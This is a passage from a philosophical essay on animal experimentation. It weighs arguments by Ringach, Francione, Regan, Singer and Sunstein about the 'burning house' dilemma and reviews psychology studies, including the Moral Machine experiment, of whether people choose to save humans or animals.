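Ringach argues from particular cases that researchers face a burning house. One is a patient with severe narrowing of the aortic valve, a condition he says kills about 75% of patients within five years of diagnosis. A surgeon can save the patient with a pig valve. Another is surfactant, a substance that keeps the lungs of premature babies from collapsing. Scientists discovered it through experiments on dogs, and Ringach credits it with saving more than 10,000 babies a year in the United States.

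A commenter on his account of the debate pointed out that if nobody acts in the fire, both the human and the animal die, but if nobody operates on the patient, the pig lives. Ringach says that anyone who gives the pig equal status must let the patient die, for the same reasons that we would not take the valve from another human. This counts against his comparison, because we may not take a valve, like the stranger's kidney, even from a human we could leave in a fire. We therefore cannot learn from the fire whether we may take the pig's valve.

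Research is also less certain than surgery. Ringach accepts that some animals will die in experiments that bring no immediate, tangible benefit, because nobody can know in advance which experiments will succeed. When the neuroscientist Tipu Aziz said that a line of research on Parkinson's disease had used perhaps 100 monkeys and helped 40,000 patients, Singer told him it was justifiable, provided there was no other way to make the discovery. Ringach objects that Singer could say so only in hindsight, and defends animal research by its record as a whole. That is a reasonable way to judge a field of science, but in the fire the rescuer can see whom the choice will save.

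### Is the conflict false?

Francione says that the conflict between sick people and laboratory dogs is false because it exists only if we already treat animals as resources. In a passage that The New Republic quotes from his book, he says we generally reject experiments on people who haven't consented, "even though we would get much better data about human illness". We do not think sick people are in conflict with the healthy people whose bodies could help to cure them.

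Ringach's article gives this some support. He explains that when scientists call animals necessary, they mostly mean that the research needs invasive methods too dangerous to use on people. Researchers could grow tumours in humans as they do in mice, but we consider that immoral. By his description, then, the necessity is partly ethical, since research needs animals largely because we have already ruled out using humans.

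Ringach complains that animal rights theorists never say clearly which emergencies allow us to favour humans. Abbate defined a genuine conflict for him as one that "arises in nature" and that we have not created by using someone as a mere thing. Ringach asks whether cancer and Alzheimer's disease are not natural enough. They are natural, but a patient's cancer does not endanger a healthy dog until a researcher decides to experiment on the dog.

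Someone who believes we may use mice will reply to Francione that the conflict between the patient and the mouse is real, because the patient needs something only the mouse can provide. We can call the conflict false only if we already accept that the mouse has a right not to be property. Francione has shown that he can consistently save the human in the fire and oppose experiments, but he needs a separate argument for that right.

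### Singer's virus

The pig was in no danger before the surgeon needed its valve. Regan defended drowning the dog in the lifeboat case while calling for an end to harmful experiments. He argued that researchers force animals into danger, whereas nobody forced the dog into the lifeboat. In their 1985 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Singer challenged him with a case in which the animal is already dying.

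Singer asks us to imagine a new virus that is killing both dogs and humans. Scientists believe they can save some of the infected only by experimenting on others, who will die. The dogs and humans are in equal danger, and nobody has coerced them into it. If Regan would drown a dog to save humans, Singer argues, he must also accept a fatal experiment on an infected dog. And because Regan thinks numbers do not matter, he would have to experiment on a million dogs rather than on one human. A utilitarian like Singer would stop at some number, so in this case Regan's supposedly abolitionist theory permits far more animal experiments than Singer's.

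Singer wrote last in the exchange, so Regan's only answer there is his argument about coercion, which he made before Singer described the virus. That argument fails because the virus case meets every condition Regan set for sacrificing the dog in the lifeboat. Regan's 2004 preface does not help him, because it allows us to harm an innocent individual to save another when the first would be harmed anyway, and the infected dog will die anyway.

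Regan could have given a better answer. The passengers in the lifeboat do not use the dog, but the scientists would, because they need its body to learn how to save the others. Regan does object to treating animals as a mere resource, but his letter ties this objection to forcing them into danger. If he had said that using the dog was wrong in itself, he could have let the passengers drown the dog and still rejected the experiment. This view has a terrible consequence, since every infected human and dog will die without the experiment. But many people accept a similar view about using humans. A court convicted the shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating the cabin boy, even though they could say that he would have died anyway.

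Singer also doubts that it matters how the dog came to be in danger. He borrows the philosopher Dale Jamieson's argument that before pulling drowning people into a lifeboat, we do not ask whether they fell in or were pushed. This is right about rescuers, but a researcher who infects a healthy dog is more like someone who pushed them in.

Ringach cites the virus as proof that an emergency can justify some animal research. At most, it would justify research on animals that already have the same fatal disease as the patients. Laboratories usually start with healthy animals, and Regan's answer about coercion does apply to that research. Singer agreed that such cases have no practical significance. He thought there were good utilitarian arguments for ending animal experiments immediately. Doing so would spare immense suffering, the lost benefits were uncertain, and scientists would have a powerful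 incentive to develop other methods.

### When the stakes are high enough

In his 2001 review of Francione's book, Sunstein calls its treatment of the benefits of animal experiments thin and superficial. Francione describes the link between experiments and human benefit as "usually very attenuated", and gives examples such as shooting cats in the head with steel pellets to study wounds. Sunstein responds by citing Pasteur's work on cholera and rabies and current research on cancer and heart disease. He adds that dogs, cats and horses have benefited too. He thinks experiments that save hundreds or thousands of people might be justified even if they are not strictly "necessary".

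Sunstein is right about the benefits. Ringach's examples include insulin, which scientists discovered in dogs and purified in rabbits, and the breast cancer drug Herceptin. Francione told Ringach in 2012 that animal research had delayed the polio vaccine, although Ringach says that Albert Sabin, who developed one of the vaccines, thought animals were needed. Francione would do better to drop such claims, because his theory does not depend on them. If animals have the same right as humans not to be used, experiments on them are wrong whatever the benefits. Francione already accepts this in his answer about the mouse and the cure for cancer.

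Sunstein's second objection does challenge the theory. He says even human rights can give way when enough is at stake, as when governments restrict speech and movement in wartime. Our refusal to experiment on unwilling people serves us well in nearly all real cases, but it might be mistaken in an extreme one. And if consequences can override human rights, they can override animal rights too.

Francione can reply that a wartime censor limits what people may say but does not treat them exclusively as means to others' ends. Conscription would be a better example for Sunstein, since it can send unwilling people to their deaths to protect others. So suppose that the right not to be used can be overridden when the stakes are high enough. Under equal consideration, the stakes would have to be as high for a dog as for a human with similar interests. If we would force a fatal experiment on an unwilling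 human only to save a million lives, we would need stakes that high before forcing one on a dog, and very few experiments could meet that standard.

Sunstein's objection therefore supports ordinary animal research only if an animal's right can be overridden much more easily than a human's. He would need a reason for this difference, such as Ringach's sliding scale. But Ringach has accepted that, in principle, the same reasoning would permit a fatal experiment on a human with the mind of a mouse.

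## Whom people choose to save in experiments

Ringach's argument relies on what most people believe about the burning house. Psychologists have given many people similar choices, usually with a sinking boat or a runaway vehicle instead of a fire. Most adults choose to save a human over an animal, but children do so much less often, and some adults would save their own pet over a stranger.

### Species or intelligence?

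A child and a dog differ in both species and intelligence, so choosing between them doesn't show which difference matters to the rescuer. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, separated the two with a story about a magical snowfall that made some people and some monkeys very clever and left others unable to speak or plan. The researchers told participants that all these people and monkeys felt pain and emotion equally. Participants then saw two sinking boats and could save one or say that they couldn't decide.

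The researchers tested 64 adults and 58 children in the United States, and 91 adults and 94 children in Spain. The children were six to ten years old. The table gives the percentage who saved the person minus the percentage who saved the monkey, so a negative number means more participants saved the monkey.

| In the two boats | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
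| Clever person, less clever monkey | 77 | −12 | 71 | 27 |
| Clever person, equally clever monkey | 62 | 14 | 60 | 18 |
| Less clever person, equally limited monkey | 58 | −3 | 56 | 22 |
| Less clever person, clever monkey | 16 | −5 | 16 | −19 |
| Clever person, monkey cleverer than any human | 20 | −41 | 9 | −45 |

Adults strongly favoured the person even when the monkey was just as clever, so intelligence cannot have been their only reason. It clearly mattered, though, because the person's lead fell to 16 points when the monkey was cleverer.

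In earlier experiments, reported in *Humans first* (2022), Caviola, Schubert and colleagues found a firmer preference for humans. They asked 250 American adults which of two patients with a fatal disease should get the only dose of medicine. When the patients were a mentally impaired human and a chimpanzee with the same mental capacities, 78% chose the human and most of the others said both choices were equally right. When the chimpanzee had the higher capacities, 66% still chose the human and 14% chose the chimpanzee.

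Many of these people seem to favour humans because of their species, which Francione calls speciesism. They may also have had other reasons. The snowfall story didn't state how long the person and the monkey could expect to live, and a rescuer trying to save the most years of life would usually save the person.

The 2022 experiments also tested whether people who favour humans think humans are worth more. Caviola and colleagues asked whom non-humans should save, and many participants said that every individual should put its own species first, which is close to James Sterba's view. Someone who thinks a chimpanzee should save another chimpanzee over a human doesn't seem to be ranking humans above chimpanzees, so their own choice to save a human is poor evidence for Ringach's claim that animals have lower status. Other participants thought that humans matter more, whoever is choosing.

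### My pet or a stranger

In *Choosing between the Emotional Dog and the Rational Pal* (2013), Topolski, Weaver and colleagues asked 573 people to imagine a bus about to hit a pet and a human, with time to save only one, and required them to choose. The pet belonged either to the participant or to someone else, and the human ranged from a foreign tourist to a sibling.

About 40% said they would save their own pet before the tourist, but only 13% would save someone else's pet. So the tie to the animal made a large difference even though the species on each side stayed the same. The tie to the human mattered as well:

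| Human in danger | Women who would save their own pet | Men who would save their own pet |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign tourist | 44.9% | 30.1% |
| Stranger from the same town | 41.9% | 27.3% |
| Distant cousin | 27.3% | 15.3% |
| Best friend | 11.9% | 3.5% |
| Grandparent | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Sibling | 4.6% | 0.9% |

The sibling is the closest match to *your* child in Francione's subtitle, and almost everyone chose to save the sibling. The 40% who chose the pet over the tourist is probably too high for the general public, because three quarters of the participants owned a pet and the researchers recruited some participants through a website for pet owners.

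Of the people who explained why they chose to save their pet over the tourist, 60% mentioned their bond with it, and only 2% said that an animal's life was just as important. Another 27% blamed the circumstances, saying for example that the tourist should have got out of the way. Such excuses suggest that some of them felt uneasy about the choice. Topolski and colleagues asked whom people *would* save, so some may have named the pet while believing that they *should* save the tourist.

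Topolski and colleagues warn that people's real behaviour may differ greatly from these answers, and nobody can ethically stage the accident to find out. In a real fire, the choice might depend largely on who was nearest the door or whom the rescuer heard first.

### A hundred dogs

Wilks et al. (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, showed 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 American adults two sinking boats, one carrying between one and 100 humans and the other between one and 100 dogs or pigs. Participants could choose which boat to save or say that they couldn't decide.

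When choosing between one human and one dog, 85% of adults saved the human and 8% saved the dog. Children were almost evenly divided, with 35% saving the human, 28% saving the dog and the rest undecided. Both groups were more likely to save the human when the animal was a pig, with 57% of children and 93% of adults doing so.

Regan would save a human before any number of dogs. When the choice was between one human and 100 dogs, 61% of adults saved the human, while 71% of children saved the dogs. The paper's abstract overstates the adult result by saying that "almost all" adults saved the human. The number of animals had more effect in Spain, where Caviola and colleagues also asked people to choose between one person and five monkeys. Adults favoured a clever person over five less clever monkeys by only 15 points, and did not favour a less clever person over them at all. The two studies used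 different animals, stories and ways of recruiting people, so we can't work out from them how many animals people think are worth one human.

Children might like dogs more than adults do, without thinking it right to save them. To check this, Wilks et al. asked another 61 children and 64 adults what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. Their answers were similar to those of the earlier participants. Children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, so they do not seem to disagree about the animals' minds.

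Familiarity with dogs may explain part of the result. On a scale from about −15 (always favouring dogs) to 15 (always favouring humans), children who regularly spent time with dogs averaged −2.3, and other children averaged 2.4. This difference was not statistically significant in the smaller Mr. X study.

Wilks et al. suggest that children learn to rank humans far above animals as they discover how people use animals. If so, the argument that Francione rejects has the order backwards. People would put humans so far ahead in a rescue partly because they already use animals. But the evidence is weak. The preference for humans did not grow between five and nine, and nobody followed the same children into adolescence. Children may also be more reluctant than adults to rank any two lives. In the snowfall experiment, American children, unlike American adults, did not favour a clever person over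 a less clever one.

The difference between children and adults also appeared in Poland. Paruzel-Czachura et al. (2024) placed LEGO figures on two railway tracks and asked 170 children aged six to nine where a runaway trolley should go. They gave 178 adults the same task with photographs. When the choice was between one human and one dog, 58% of the children and 83% of the adults saved the human. When it was between one human and one chimpanzee, 72% of the children and 89% of the adults did.

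Ringach's sliding scale of moral status places great apes just below humans. The Polish adults rated chimpanzees as more intelligent than dogs but were less willing to save them. Even if popular intuition is evidence for a scale of moral status, these responses do not support Ringach's.

### Dogs and criminals

The largest study is an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected nearly 40 million decisions from players in 233 countries and territories. Players decided who would die by choosing whether the car stayed on course or swerved. To test preferences between species, the game put humans on one side and an equal number of pets on the other.

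Sparing humans over pets was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing more lives and sparing the young. The preference for humans was weaker in Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Men and more religious players favoured humans somewhat more, but no demographic group favoured pets. The players were volunteers, so they do not represent their countries exactly.

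The four characters that players spared most were a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. Most of the other experiments described the human only as a person, so they may understate how many people would save the *child* in Francione's fire.

Criminals ranked much lower, below dogs but above cats, according to Jalopnik's *Massive Study Shows People Think Autonomous Cars Should Kill Criminals Before Dogs*. This supports the point Francione makes with his Hitler example, that facts other than species can decide a rescue. Players weren't even told what the criminal had done. But the ranking compares each character with an ordinary adult, so it doesn't show how many players would save a dog over a criminal.

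Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, told Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* that putting dogs before criminals was unethical. If he is right, a popular preference can be wrong. Anyone who cites majority opinion about the child and the mouse therefore has to explain why it deserves more trust than majority opinion about the criminal and the dog. Most people in a slave society might have agreed that free people should be rescued before slaves, but their agreement would not have justified the preference.

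A survey's format can also make a preference look stronger than it is. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the game seemed to show people valuing some humans above others only because of the kind of dilemma it used. The medicine experiment let people treat both patients equally, and 67% did so when the patients were two humans with different mental capacities. But only about a fifth did so when the patients were a human and an equally capable chimpanzee, so the preference for humans over animals does not depend on forcing people to choose.

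Caviola and colleagues think that such findings could still contribute to the moral debate. Philosophers often defend the priority of humans by citing reason or moral agency, but most participants favoured the human even when the chimpanzee had the same capacities. These reasons therefore do not fully explain the common intuition, and philosophers can't simply count the intuition as support for them. The reasons may still be good ones, and species may still matter morally.

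### From saving humans to using animals

Francione, Regan and Singer all accept saving the human while opposing much of what people do to animals, so a person can hold both views. It is much less clear how often the public does.

The best evidence that people's rescue choices are linked to their general views about animals comes from the Speciesism Scale, a questionnaire by Caviola, Everett and Faber. It asks people whether they agree with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." In the medicine experiment, Caviola and colleagues found that people with higher scores were more likely to favour the human over the chimpanzee, whatever the two patients' mental capacities. This is unsurprising, because thinking that animals always count for less is a reason to save the human. It would be more useful to know how many of the people who save the human also oppose animal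 farming or animal experiments.

According to *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, British children aged nine to eleven scored lower than adults on speciesism and found eating animals less acceptable. In other studies, children were also less inclined than adults to save humans first. But these studies tested different children, so they do not show that a child who saves the dog is more likely to object to eating meat.

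Even a link between the same people's choices and attitudes could have another cause. *Utilitarianism and the Moral Status of Animals* describes a French study by Laurent Bègue and Pierre-Jean Laine, who asked people whether they would push a man to his death to stop a runaway trolley. Those who said they would had more hostile attitudes to animals, although the dilemma involved no animals. A general willingness to cause harm might explain both.

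Other experiments suggest that people who put humans first in a rescue do not always do so in other situations. Paruzel-Czachura et al. also asked their Polish participants who should get a snack. Most adults had saved the human from the trolley, but 61% gave the snack to the dog and 29% to the person. Perhaps they thought the dog was less able to find its own food, or enjoyed the idea of feeding it.

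People also seem to see limits on killing animals, though weaker ones than for humans. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports a study in which 603 Americans rated whether it was permissible to kill or destroy ten of something to save 100 of the same kind. Average ratings, where higher meant more permissible, were 3.3 for humans, 4.7 for animals and 5.8 for objects such as paintings. This fits the view that animals have a weaker right than humans better than the view that they are mere things.

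*Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025) reports three studies, with 472 participants, of how people judge killing and torture. People judged torturing an animal to be worse than killing it, but this difference shrank or reversed when the victim was human. A preference for humans because they are human helped explain why people gave more weight to human deaths, but it mattered less in their judgements about suffering. Someone could therefore save the human every time and still object strongly to what animals suffer on farms and in laboratories. That view fits Singer's position better than Francione's, which also rules out painless killing for food.
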